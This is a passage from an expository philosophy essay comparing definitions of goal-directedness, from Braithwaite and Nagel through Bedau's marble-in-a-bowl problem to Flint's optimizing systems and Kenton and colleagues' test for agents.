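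Kodaj handles this kind of case by adding persistence, which he takes from Nagel. He defines having a goal as having a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it. He argues that a rat that found the food from one entrance and only scratched its ear at the others would not be directed at feeding, and that a rat that stopped at obstacles it could overcome is probably not hungry. Braithwaite did not need a separate condition for obstacles, because a shut passage is one more circumstance in which the rat does or does not reach the food. But his definition does not distinguish a rat that turns back at a shut door and tries another way from a rat whose habitual path happened never to go through that door.

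### Nagel: parts that compensate for one another

An observer can apply either of these definitions without opening the system. Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, gave a definition in chapter 12 of *The Structure of Science* (1961) that also states what the system's internal parts must be like. His former student Suppes writes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012) that Nagel favored the approach of Sommerhoff and Wiener because it applied to physical systems as well as biological ones.

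Nagel considered a system with parts A, B and C, whose states at any moment jointly determine whether the system is in a certain condition, G. Suppose the system is in G and A then changes. Nagel called this change a *primary variation* if it would take the system out of G if B and C stayed the same. The system is *directively organized* with respect to G if, for every primary variation in A within some range, B and C would change in a way that keeps the system in G or brings it back. He called these compensating changes *adaptive variations*. He also required that the states of the parts be able to vary independently of one another at any given moment.

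Nagel used the regulation of body temperature as an example. The body produces heat through its metabolism and can produce more by shivering. It loses heat through the skin, less when the blood vessels near the surface narrow and more when they widen. If production and loss are equal, the temperature stays the same.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a person with a body temperature of 37 degrees Celsius is in a room at 17 degrees. Let A be the heat from metabolism, B the heat the skin loses for each degree of difference between the body and the room, and C the heat from shivering, all measured in watts. The difference is 20 degrees, so the heat gained minus the heat lost is A + C − 20B, and body temperature holds steady when this is zero. Suppose also that the blood vessels can vary B between 3 and 8, and that shivering can add up to 40 watts. G is the condition that body temperature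 is between 36.5 and 37.5 degrees.

| | A, metabolism | B, loss per degree | C, shivering | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Metabolism falls, nothing responds | 60 | 4 | 0 | −20 |
| Vessels narrow | 60 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Vessels stay as they were, muscles shiver | 60 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Metabolism falls further, both respond | 40 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Metabolism rises, vessels widen | 120 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
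| Metabolism rises too far | 180 | 8 | 0 | +20 |

A shortfall of 20 watts would cool an adult by roughly 0.3 degrees an hour, so without a response the person would leave G in less than two hours. The fall in metabolism from 80 to 60 watts is therefore a primary variation. The narrowing of the vessels and the shivering are adaptive variations. At 180 watts the vessels are as wide as they can be and the body still gains heat. A real person would sweat, which would add a fourth part to the system, but every system of this kind has a limit beyond which the other parts can no longer compensate.

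The same scheme covers changes outside the system. If the room cools by five degrees, the difference becomes 25 degrees, and a person at rest with B at 4 would lose 100 watts while producing only 80. The vessels can restore the balance by narrowing until B is 3.2.

The body shows some plasticity as well as persistence, because it can make up the same shortfall either by losing less heat or by producing more. Someone who knows the parts can also predict the outcome of untried experiments. If a drug kept B at 4, shivering could still make up for a 20-watt fall in metabolism, but if a second drug also prevented shivering, the body could not make up for the fall. Someone who didn't know the parts might conclude from the first experiment that the drug had no effect on temperature regulation, when it had removed one of the body's two ways of making up the shortfall.

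The drawback is that the observer has to know what the system's parts are, and there may be more than one way to divide it up. Under Braithwaite's definition, by contrast, an observer could study the rat without knowing anything about its nose.

Nagel wanted the definition to show that biology does not need a special kind of explanation. On his account, talk of goals is legitimate, but it describes an arrangement of causes of a kind that physicists also study. He pointed out that physicists can state even classical mechanics in terms that sound teleological, using principles on which a body follows the path that minimizes or maximizes some quantity.

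Nagel was less certain that the line between goal-directed systems and others is fixed. In a passage that Suppes quotes, he recalled that before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because of the doctrine of "natural places". Later physics reclassified them. He considered it at least an open question whether the present distinction always has an objective basis, or whether the same system may fall on either side depending on the analyst's perspective. Okasha reads Nagel, along with most of his contemporaries, as assuming that goal-directedness is an objective property, which fits Nagel's later work better than this passage.

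### The 1977 lectures and the argument about programs

Nagel returned to the subject in his John Dewey Lectures, *Teleology Revisited*, which he gave at Columbia in March 1977. In the first lecture he compared three views of goal-directedness, which he called the intentional, program and system-property views. He defended the last, which holds that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organized.

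Nagel now gave plasticity and persistence as the two marks of such a system. The changes that make it persistent must occur within the system, and they need to compensate only for disturbances that are not too large. His example was the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 percent. If someone drinks a lot, the kidneys excrete more water. If she sweats heavily, they retain it, and she becomes thirsty and drinks. The body can return to the normal level from above or below, and it can correct a shortage in more than one way.

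Persistence in this sense essentially restates the 1961 definition in words. Both definitions depend on what a disturbance would have done if nothing had compensated for it. Plasticity is a separate criterion that the earlier account left implicit, although a system with several compensating parts will often have it, as the table for body temperature shows.

On the intentional view, the basic case of goal-directedness is a person who wants something and acts on beliefs about how to get it. Taylor had proposed an account of this kind in 1950. Nagel saw its appeal, since the cause of the action is a present intention and not a future event, but he thought it could not cover organisms that have no intentions, or parts of organisms, or machines. Woodfield had tried to extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied with the example of a tadpole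 developing into a frog. He saw no useful sense in which whatever represents the adult frog in the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Nagel seems right about the tadpole, though Woodfield might answer that our talk of the tadpole's goal is then only a figure of speech.

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held the program view. According to Nahas, Mayr believed that the problem of teleology had been solved by 1974. Nahas quotes his definition of a *teleonomic* process or behavior as one "which owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". The program is primarily a set of instructions in an organism's DNA, shaped by natural selection. It exists before the behavior begins, so here too nothing in the future has to act on the present. Mayr called a program closed if the genes fix its instructions completely and open if experience can modify it, and he thought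 that most complex animal behavior came from open programs. One of his examples was the salmon that returns to the stream where it hatched. He allowed that negative feedback often helps a process reach its end more precisely, but he denied that feedback makes the process goal-directed.

Nagel used the knee-jerk reflex as a counterexample to the idea that control by a program is enough to make a process goal-directed. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the muscle at the front of the thigh contracts and the lower leg swings forward. This reflex clearly comes from an inherited program, but it has no persistence. If the doctor holds the leg still, the muscle contracts and then relaxes, and the body makes no other movement to raise the foot.

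The example works if the behavior in question is the kick. But if a standing person's knee starts to give way, the thigh muscle stretches and the same reflex makes it contract, which helps straighten the leg. This contraction does compensate for a disturbance, and the goal state is plausibly an upright posture. The doctor's tap triggers the correction when there is nothing to correct. Mayr could therefore reply that the program does serve a goal and that Nagel was looking at too small a piece of behavior. However, this reply only partly helps Mayr, because it identifies the goal by Nagel's criterion, which is to find something that the body keeps constant despite disturbances.

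Nagel also found the program view's distinction between open and closed programs clear enough in principle but hard, if not impossible, to apply. Mayr had set apart processes that reach an end automatically, which he called teleomatic. Nagel argued that consistently excluding automatic processes would rule out some that Mayr wanted to keep, such as the workings of a clock. Rosenblueth and colleagues, by contrast, had excluded clocks.

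Okasha thinks the objection that mattered most to Nagel is that we cannot observe the program. We judge that the salmon is making for its home stream by watching salmon, not by reading their DNA, so our idea of goal-directedness must have some other source. Okasha finds this unconvincing because how we usually recognize goal-directed behavior is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. A program might make behavior goal-directed even if nobody can see the program.

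Okasha is right about the general point, but the objection would also count against Nagel's own definition, because an observer watching someone in a cold room cannot see most of the compensating changes it requires. Mayr's wording creates a different problem for him. If a process *owes* its goal-directedness to a program, the program explains why the process is goal-directed, but we still need to know what goal-directedness is. Mayr did say that a teleonomic process has an endpoint and stops on reaching it, but the knee-jerk has an endpoint too. Plasticity and persistence would supply the missing definition, and Mayr could then use the program to explain how organisms come to have them.

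A readable program probably would not settle what the goal is, either. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day (Okasha corrects some of the details). An experimenter can use artificial lights to show that the movement keeps the light around the plankton roughly constant. Natural selection probably favored the movement because of something that goes along with the light level, such as safety from predators. Someone who read the plankton's program would presumably find instructions for responding to light and nothing about predators. She would still have to decide whether the goal was to keep the light constant or to gain the benefit for which natural selection preserved the instructions. The experiment at least shows which condition the plankton keep steady when the light level no longer goes along with that benefit.

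The definitions ask for different amounts of knowledge about the inside of a system, but each one includes cases that did not occur.

| Definition | Behavior | Mechanism | Counterfactual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerhoff (1950) | A response fits a circumstance, and together they lead to the goal condition | An earlier variable influences both the response and the circumstance, by any means | For other values of that variable, matched pairs would lead to the goal condition and mismatched pairs would not |
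| Braithwaite (1947, 1953) | The behavior can end in the goal under more than one set of conditions | No requirement, though knowledge of the mechanism is one way to find out which conditions these are | The goal would follow under every set of conditions in the class |
| Nagel (1961) | The system stays in G or returns to it | Several parts jointly determine whether the system is in G, and their states can vary independently | A change in one part would remove G if the others stayed the same, and for any such change within a range the others would compensate |
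| Nagel (1977) | The system reaches or keeps its goal with plasticity and persistence | The parts are organized so that they compensate for disturbances, with no need for a program or an intention | Other paths or starting points would also lead to the goal, and disturbances would prevent it if nothing compensated |

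## Marbles and pendulums: systems that pass the test without seeming to have a goal

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. If someone flicks it, it rolls back and forth and settles there again. It reaches the same state from many starting points, so it has plasticity, and it returns there after a disturbance, so it has persistence. A pendulum in a gust of wind behaves the same way. Yet almost nobody thinks either has a goal. This objection to the criteria is called the *equilibrium problem*, a name from Bedau (1992), *Goal-directed systems and the good*.

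A definition that excluded everything that settles into equilibrium would also exclude the organs that keep the water in a mammal's blood near 90 percent, which are a standard example of a goal-directed system. Nagel conceded that persistence and plasticity occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". If all of these counted, he thought, calling a system goal-directed would no longer distinguish it from anything. Bedau adds that we would then attribute the wrong goals to faulty systems. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has jammed and holds the room at 12 degrees whatever the weather. We would want to say that it fails to reach its goal, but judging by what it persistently maintains, its goal is 12 degrees.

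Russell had faced a similar problem with a stone rolling downhill, which he excluded because it does not "actively" persist. Nagel looked for a condition that an observer could check without detecting effort.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's 1961 definition required that the states of a system's parts be able to vary independently. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. In a cold room, for example, no law of physics prevents a person's metabolism from falling while the blood vessels in the skin stay unchanged.

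The marble seems different. Suppose it sits in a round bowl with a radius of 50 centimeters. When the marble is 5 centimeters from the center, the force pulling it back along the surface is a tenth of its weight. At 10 centimeters, it is a fifth. No other force is possible at those positions, so the size of the disturbance determines the size of the correction. As Tugby (2024) puts it in *Teleology*, the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces the ball and the force that restores it.

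Nagel did not make clear, however, which variables have to be independent. Bedau tested five readings on a series of pendulums and on the kidneys and muscles. In his simplified account, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. A successful reading would count the kidneys and muscles as goal-directed, but none of the pendulums.

| What must be independent | Marble or simple pendulum | Rubber-band or balloon pendulum | Magnetic pendulum | Kidneys and muscles |
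|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any two variables that govern the system | excluded | included | included | included |
| 2. Two restoring forces | excluded | excluded | included | included |
| 3. Two restoring forces, which must also be coordinated | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| 4. The disturbing forces and the restoring forces | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| 5. The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | included | included | included | included |

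Under the first reading, a pendulum can qualify if some irrelevant variable affects it. If the weight hangs from a rubber band, the pendulum's length changes with air temperature. If the whole pendulum hangs from a balloon, changes in air pressure move it up and down, which slightly alters the pull of gravity. Neither temperature nor air pressure follows from gravity, so each pendulum has two independent variables, but neither pendulum has a goal. Bedau points out that these cases are not far-fetched, since most real pendulums are subject to some independent influence of this kind. The first reading therefore excludes little except idealized pendulums.

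Temperature and air pressure do nothing to bring the weight back, which suggests the second reading. The kidneys and the muscles both help restore the water level, whereas only gravity brings back the weight in the rubber-band and balloon pendulums. But if the weight is steel and a magnet is underneath, gravity and magnetism both pull it back to the lowest point.

On a third reading, "coordinated" could mean that the restoring forces work together. This would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet do not work together, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the water in the blood and not to what the other is doing. If "coordinated" means only that both forces respond to the same variable, the kidneys and muscles qualify, but so does the magnetic pendulum, because both of its forces depend on the position of the weight. Bedau adds that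 some more complex equilibrium systems meet even the strict version, so it wrongly includes some systems as well as wrongly excluding others.

The fourth reading uses Nagel's reason for excluding the simple pendulum, which is that the disturbance and the correction are not independent. This excludes every pendulum in the series, but also any goal-directed system that works properly, because persistence consists in corrections that match disturbances. A mammal's kidneys would meet the independence condition if they removed the same amount of water however much the animal drank, but this would make the animal very ill.

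Woodfield pressed this criticism, and in his 1977 lectures Nagel answered with the fifth reading. He now discounted any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning arms spreads wider and reduces the steam supply. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because the link between them comes from how the machine was built and not from a law of nature. In the marble's case, Nagel thought, the laws of nature do supply the link.

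As a counterexample, Bedau supposes that someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides. The marble then no longer returns when pushed, so the link between disturbance and correction also depended on how the system was put together. The marble and bowl pass the test for the same reason as the engine and its governor.

Bedau's objection seems right. The laws of motion determine the restoring force on a marble only once we know the shape of the bowl, just as they determine the spread of a governor's arms only once we know how the arms connect to the engine. Nagel might have answered that a disconnected governor's arms can spread by any amount, whereas a marble on a flat table has no restoring force at all. But if we make the bowl's sides steeper or shallower instead of removing them, the force 5 centimeters from the center can also take many values. To treat the cases differently, Nagel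 would need some reason to count a bowl's shape as part of nature and a governor's linkage as part of a system.

Tugby describes another repair, requiring negative feedback. A loose version of this requirement does not exclude the marble, because its distance from the bottom produces a force that reduces that distance. Tugby means a system with a part that acts as a detector and a loop in which the output affects the next input. This excludes the marble, but an observer has to look at the mechanism to apply it. The 1943 classification by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gives another reason to exclude the marble. Its return is passive behavior, because the push that sent it up the side also supplied the energy for rolling back.

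Bedau also considered the suggestion that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be too simple or direct. He answered with an absurd machine that includes a balloon, two coupled pendulums, a rubber band whose length depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge, and an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The machine is complicated and indirect but still has no goal, so complexity alone is not enough. The example leaves open whether some other arrangement of parts would be enough, because none of Bedau's additions enables the pendulum to do anything new when something gets in its way. A pendulum with a sensor and a motor that freed the weight whenever it caught on something would be harder to dismiss.

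### An observer's interest and a system's good

Perhaps the difference lies outside the mechanism. On one view, a persistent and plastic system is goal-directed only relative to people who take an interest in the state it maintains. We care about the speed of a steam engine but not about where a marble ends up. Bedau gives three reasons to reject this view. It implies that there were no goal-directed systems before there were people. It also denies goals to living things that nobody ever discovers. And caring intensely about whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal.

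Bedau proposed instead that a goal-directed system's behavior must be of value to something. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its steady speed. He offered this only as a necessary condition, and allowed that it may be enough for a suitable person to have believed or intended that the behavior would be of value.

Bedau's main argument starts with an ordinary marble in a bowl and adds a beneficiary. A creature might have a marble and bowl as an organ of balance, or a person might put them on a surface to find out whether it is steady. The marble moves as it did before, but now its movement serves a purpose. One could reply that the complexity of the larger system around the marble makes the difference. Bedau answers that a complex solar system might also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would have a goal.

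The example may establish less than Bedau wanted. Tugby distinguishes having a function from having a goal. A coat peg has a function when people use it to pursue their goals, but it is not complex enough to have goal-directed behavior of its own. A marble that someone uses as an instrument seems similar to the coat peg. Bedau says the marble is part of a goal-directed system that includes the person, which is plausible, but the person would have had goals without the marble.

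Bedau's view also requires an account of which things can benefit. He holds that water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone thinks. Water flowing into an emptying bath sustains the vortex over the drain, but it isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. He thinks biologists can discover whether a plant is flourishing, so appealing to its good need not make goals subjective. But some goal-directed behavior benefits nobody. A moth that circles a lightbulb gains nothing by it, and no person intended the behavior. One could reply that steering by light usually benefits moths, but this relies on the history of the behavior rather than the behavior itself.

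### Behavior that occurs because of what it tends to bring about

Larry Wright, who discussed the plankton that keep the light around them constant, made a thing's history central. According to his 1976 book *Teleological Explanations*, a behavior B occurs for the sake of a goal G if two things are true:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The marble meets the first condition, since rolling tends to take it to the bottom, but it does not meet the second. If someone presses a dent into the side of the bowl and releases the marble just above it, the marble starts rolling exactly as before, then stops in the dent. It rolls because the surface slopes beneath it, whether or not rolling leads to the bottom. By contrast, a rat that turns left in a maze because turning left has led to food will eventually stop turning left if an experimenter moves the food.

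Wright's second condition also rules out the faulty heater whose switch closes in damp air, which Sommerhoff's definition let through. This heater keeps the house warm, but that is not why it comes on. A working thermostat meets the condition through its makers, who chose its design because it keeps rooms warm.

A drawback of requiring the right history is that behavior no longer settles whether a system is goal-directed. Two heaters could respond alike in every experiment, yet only the one with the right history would be goal-directed. Tolman and McDougall wanted a mark of purpose that an observer could find by experimenting on an animal. The history of an unfamiliar animal or machine may be hard to learn. For a trained model, the relevant history would include its training.

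The philosopher Lowell Nissen raised other objections in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (online 2022). Wright meant to extend his account from intentional human action to other behavior by a kind of metaphor, but Nissen denied that the account fits even intentional action. For example, someone may walk to a shop for milk because she believes it has some. If the shop sold its last bottle an hour ago, her walk does not tend to bring about her having milk, though getting milk is still her goal. Nissen also argued that Wright's account of nonhuman behavior still risks making a future event cause a present one. This problem seems manageable for the rat, because its earlier successes explain why it turns left now. It is harder to see what would explain a goal-directed movement of a kind that no animal had made before.

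### Accepting the marble as a simple case

None of these conditions easily excludes the marble without losing something else, and some writers would rather include it. Tugby asks why we should not call a ball in a bowl goal-directed, but less so than a homing missile. Braithwaite and Nagel both accepted that persistence and plasticity come in degrees. The ball compensates for only a narrow range of changes, and it does not return if someone takes it out of the bowl. Tugby suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed to call the ball goal-directed, since in 1950 they cited a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of purposeful behavior.

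The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock defend this position with *field theory*, which explains what makes persistence and plasticity possible. In this theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure, a field, that guides it. The standard example in *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea, 2021) is a torpedo that follows the sound from a ship. The sound fills the water around the ship, so it can guide the torpedo from any release point, even after a current has pushed the torpedo off course. The torpedo's machinery turns the rudder but contains no information about where the ship is. Similarly, young sunflowers turn to follow the sun but stop in a greenhouse where the light source is fixed.

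Babcock and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as the hallmarks of goal-directedness, and fields as its explanation rather than its definition. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) apply this view to the ball in a bowl, which they say is goal-directed to some degree because gravity guides it. They measure the degree partly by the number of nested levels of guidance, and the ball has only one. A dung beetle rolling its dung ball away from the pile keeps a straight course by the light of the Milky Way, but it also has nested systems inside its body that turn this guidance into movement. Alongside these, it has other nested systems for avoiding obstacles and regulating its physiology.

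The account fits torpedoes and sunflowers better than it fits the marble. Gravity pulls in nearly the same direction everywhere in the bowl, so it provides no information about where the bottom is. If someone turns the bowl upside down and puts the marble on top, the gravitational field is the same but the marble rolls away. The marble is guided mostly by the shape of the bowl. Babcock and McShea could count the bowl as part of the field, since they count almost any larger structure that encloses a smaller thing as a field, including the skin of a balloon around its gas. But counting so many things as fields makes it less informative to say that a field guides the marble.

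The software researcher Alex Flint reached a similar verdict without appealing to fields in *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), an essay on what AI researchers mean by optimization. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. One example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run with another number in the basin, the program improves that number and still arrives at about 1.414. But −1 is outside the basin, and from there the program arrives at about −1.414, the other root.

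The definition excludes many systems. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the system doesn't qualify because a drop that gets out doesn't tend to go back in. A ball in a valley does meet the definition, and Flint accepts it as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it.

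Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness, by how clearly they divide into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on (*duality*), and by how easily a tiny change can give them a new target (*retargetability*). A thermostat also meets the definition if we treat it, the heater, and the room as one system.

| | Marble and bowl | Thermostat, heater and room |
|---|---|---|
| Target configurations | Marble at the bottom | Room close to the set temperature |
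| Basin of attraction | Any position inside the rim | Any temperature from which the room can warm or cool to the set one |
| Robust to | Pushes that keep it inside the rim | Cold weather or an open window, if the heater is strong enough |
| Not robust to | A barrier on the side of the bowl | A cut wire |
| Duality | No obvious division | Thermostat and heater act on the air |
| Retargetability | Low: someone has to tilt or reshape the bowl | High: someone can turn a dial slightly |

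These comparisons capture much of what seems different about the thermostat without making the marble a special case. They don't identify which part of a system has the goal. Flint thinks this question often has no answer, like the question of which part of a planet and its star is doing the orbiting. A tree grows toward its full size and can recover from losing branches, but no one part of it does the optimizing.

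### Changing what an action does

To identify the agent within a larger system, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit fits this definition, because it would choose different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

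Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter can change the ice, the placement of the cheese, or both, and see whether the mouse changes its choice.

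| Chance of ending up where it tries to go | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, for instance through repeated trials. If it then switches as the table predicts, it is choosing its direction for the sake of some result of going that way. To find out which result, we can make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If it then stops reacting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. This partly answers Taylor's question about how an observer can tell the goal of an action from its other effects.

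The marble in its bowl fails the test much as the rock does. Tilting the bowl changes where the marble comes to rest, but this is not adaptation, because the marble follows the slope both before and after the tilt. It would also follow the slope into a dent or through a hole in the side. Similarly, James's iron filings press against a card forever instead of going around it.

A thermostat also fails the test. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature drops below the set level, the thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Ashby's automatic pilot failed in the same way when a mechanic connected it backwards. His homeostat, by contrast, changed its settings until the unwanted movement stopped, so it adapted in something like the required sense.

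The test is therefore much stricter than persistence and plasticity. It excludes the marble, but it also excludes the torpedo, the cyberneticians' model of purpose, because a torpedo would not adapt if its rudder were connected backward. Kenton and colleagues respond by widening the system to include the process that created it. A thermostat and its design process together count as an agent, because the designers would have designed the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. In the researchers' view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from this process. The idea resembles Wright's second condition, but it concerns what the thermostat's makers would have done in other circumstances rather than why the thermostat exists.

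For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They generally do not count the finished policy as an agent, because it stays fixed when its actions start to have different effects. A language-model agent is harder to classify. The numbers that make up its model also usually stay fixed during a run, but the harness reports the result of each action, so the model can choose differently once an action stops working as it did before.

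## Goals that are absent, impossible or more than one

An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance supposed to turn lead into gold, plainly has a goal, but nothing she does ever achieves it. Conversely, a marble reaches the same place again and again without seeming to have a goal. In *Thoughts on teleology* (1958), the American philosopher Israel Scheffler used searches like the alchemist's to criticize behavioral accounts of purpose. He and later critics also raised goals that a system cannot reach and behavior that fits several goals equally well.

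### Searching for something that does not exist

In the feedback account, signals from the goal direct the behavior. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) recounts Scheffler's objection that people can pursue the philosopher's stone or the Holy Grail, although neither can send a signal. Tugby adds that such a search cannot be plastic, because there are no alternative routes to something that does not exist.

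The objection about signals partly depends on confusing a goal object, such as a torpedo's target, with a goal state. A torpedo follows a signal from its target, but feedback in general does not require a signal from the goal. If a room is at 12 degrees and its thermostat is set to 20, the goal state doesn't exist yet, so it can't send a signal. The thermostat needs only a reading of the present temperature and a setting to compare it with. The alchemist can likewise try each new substance on a piece of lead, see that the lead is still lead, and try another.

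This reply leaves a wider problem about failure. Nissen complained that definitions like Braithwaite's depend on "trial and success", since an observer learns a system's goal by seeing systems of that kind reach it. Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. The obvious answer is the counterfactual that the dog would have gone out if the door had opened. Similarly, the alchemist would have stopped looking if one of her substances had turned lead into gold.

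Nissen doubted that such counterfactuals always match the goal. In Tugby's version, there is a deep freeze outside the cave. If the door opened, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and stay in, so the counterfactual would give the wrong goal. We could add "provided that its goal does not change", but that would make the definition of a goal circular.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, compares this with a debate about dispositions such as fragility. Suppose we define a live wire as one from which current would flow if a conductor touched it. A live wire fitted with a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact would not meet this definition. The philosopher David Lewis proposed asking instead whether current would flow if the wire kept the inner property that makes it live for long enough. We could hold the dog's inner state fixed in the same way, but we would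 have to know which parts of that state matter, and the method would not deal with interference from outside.

Woodfield considered a different proviso, that the behavior would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacles. But obstacles are hard to define. Nobody could list them all, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the goal, the proviso amounts to saying that the dog would have got out unless something had stopped it, which is true of any outcome. Tugby suspects that the dog's goal explains what it would do if the door opened, and so cannot consist in facts about what it would do.

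He may be right about what a goal is, but an observer can still use the counterfactual as evidence. If the door opens on fifty days and the dog leaves on all but the five coldest, it was probably trying to get out. The observer is then relying on the share of cases in which the dog leaves, which depends on which cases she includes, as it did for Braithwaite's definition.

### Goals out of reach

In 1984 the philosopher Douglas Ehring objected that Nagel's definition cannot handle goals that a system is unable to reach. Lee and McShea trace the difficulty to Nagel's requirement that the system be able to adjust its parts until it finds a combination that achieves the goal. If no combination does, the definition implies that the system was never directed at that goal.

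Suppose a thermostat is set to 30 degrees in a house that its heater can warm only to 22. The heater runs constantly at full power, so if someone opens a window and the room cools, it can't do any more. It behaves like a heater with no thermostat. But on a hot day, or after someone has insulated the walls, the room may reach 30 degrees, and then the heater will switch off. In this case the goal is impossible only in some circumstances, and an observer can discover the goal by changing those circumstances.

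Other goals are impossible in all circumstances. For centuries people tried to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians proved in 1882 that this is impossible. If the circle's radius is 1, the square's side must be the square root of π, about 1.77245. Someone might construct a side of 1.78, find it too long, and improve it to 1.773 and then 1.7725. She never reaches her goal, but she gets nearer to it by correcting her errors.

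The best reply to Ehring is therefore to require only progress toward the goal. Tugby's restatement of Nagel's definition allows for a system that is only tending toward the goal state. However, progress toward one state is also progress toward similar states, so it doesn't show which one is the goal. Perhaps the person with the compass only wants a side that is correct to four decimal places. We can test this by giving her such a side and seeing whether she carries on, then repeat the test for five or six places. But we will never see her stop because she has succeeded, and Tolman and Russell both treated stopping on success as a mark of purpose.

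Ehring's critique of Nagel also includes a bird of prey whose goal is supposed to be killing, but which systematically misses its aim and usually only wounds its prey. Tugby suggests filling in the story by supposing that strange shadows disorient the bird. If so, an observer could remove the shadows and see whether it starts to kill. She could also offer it an animal that is already wounded, which a bird that aimed only to wound would presumably ignore. If no experiment of this kind made any difference, it would be fair to ask why we should believe that the bird's goal was to kill, since the example only stipulates that it was.

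### The cat at the mousehole

Scheffler also described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole that nothing comes out of. We would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, and presumably it would chase one that came out. But it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals". When the behavior reaches no goal, what the observer sees is consistent with countless hypotheses about the goal.

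The cat would like cream, but that doesn't show that it is crouching to get some. To find out what the crouching is for, an observer can change what it is likely to lead to. If she blocks the hole and the cat gives up, or if the mice move to another hole and the cat follows, the crouching depends on the mice. Moving the cream to another shelf would probably not change where the cat crouches. Kenton and colleagues used the same kind of experiment to test whether their mouse was choosing its direction to get the cheese.

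A system's goal is harder to identify when success brings several things at once. Tugby mentions his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night without waking his parents. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. If a parent had woken and fed him, he might have stopped crying, but this wouldn't have shown whether he wanted the milk or the cuddle, because someone who feeds a baby usually holds him too. The parent would have to offer a cuddle without milk to find out.

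### A goal represented inside the system

If behavior doesn't determine the goal, perhaps something inside the system does. The philosopher Fred Adams proposed in 1979 that a feedback system responds to a representation of its target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial, rather than to signals from the target itself. This would account for all the cases so far. An alchemist can have an idea of a stone that doesn't exist, a dial can point to 30 degrees in a house that never gets warmer than 22, and a cat can have a mouse in mind while it crouches. It would also give the right goal for Bedau's jammed thermostat, which holds a room at 12 degrees although someone has set it to 20.

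Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) also places the goal inside the system, in a state that is or resembles wanting. But according to Tugby, Woodfield holds that we are using a metaphor drawn from minds when we say a thermostat represents something.

This reply requires an observer to look inside the system and decide what its parts represent. A thermostat's dial seems easy to read only because its maker printed numbers on it, and the thermostat would work just as well without them. Suppose its thermometer reads two degrees too high, so that the room stays at 18 when the dial is at 20. If we say the dial represents 18, we are interpreting it by the thermostat's behavior. If we say 20, we are relying on what its makers or users intended, but Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might seek out victims its designer never meant it to.

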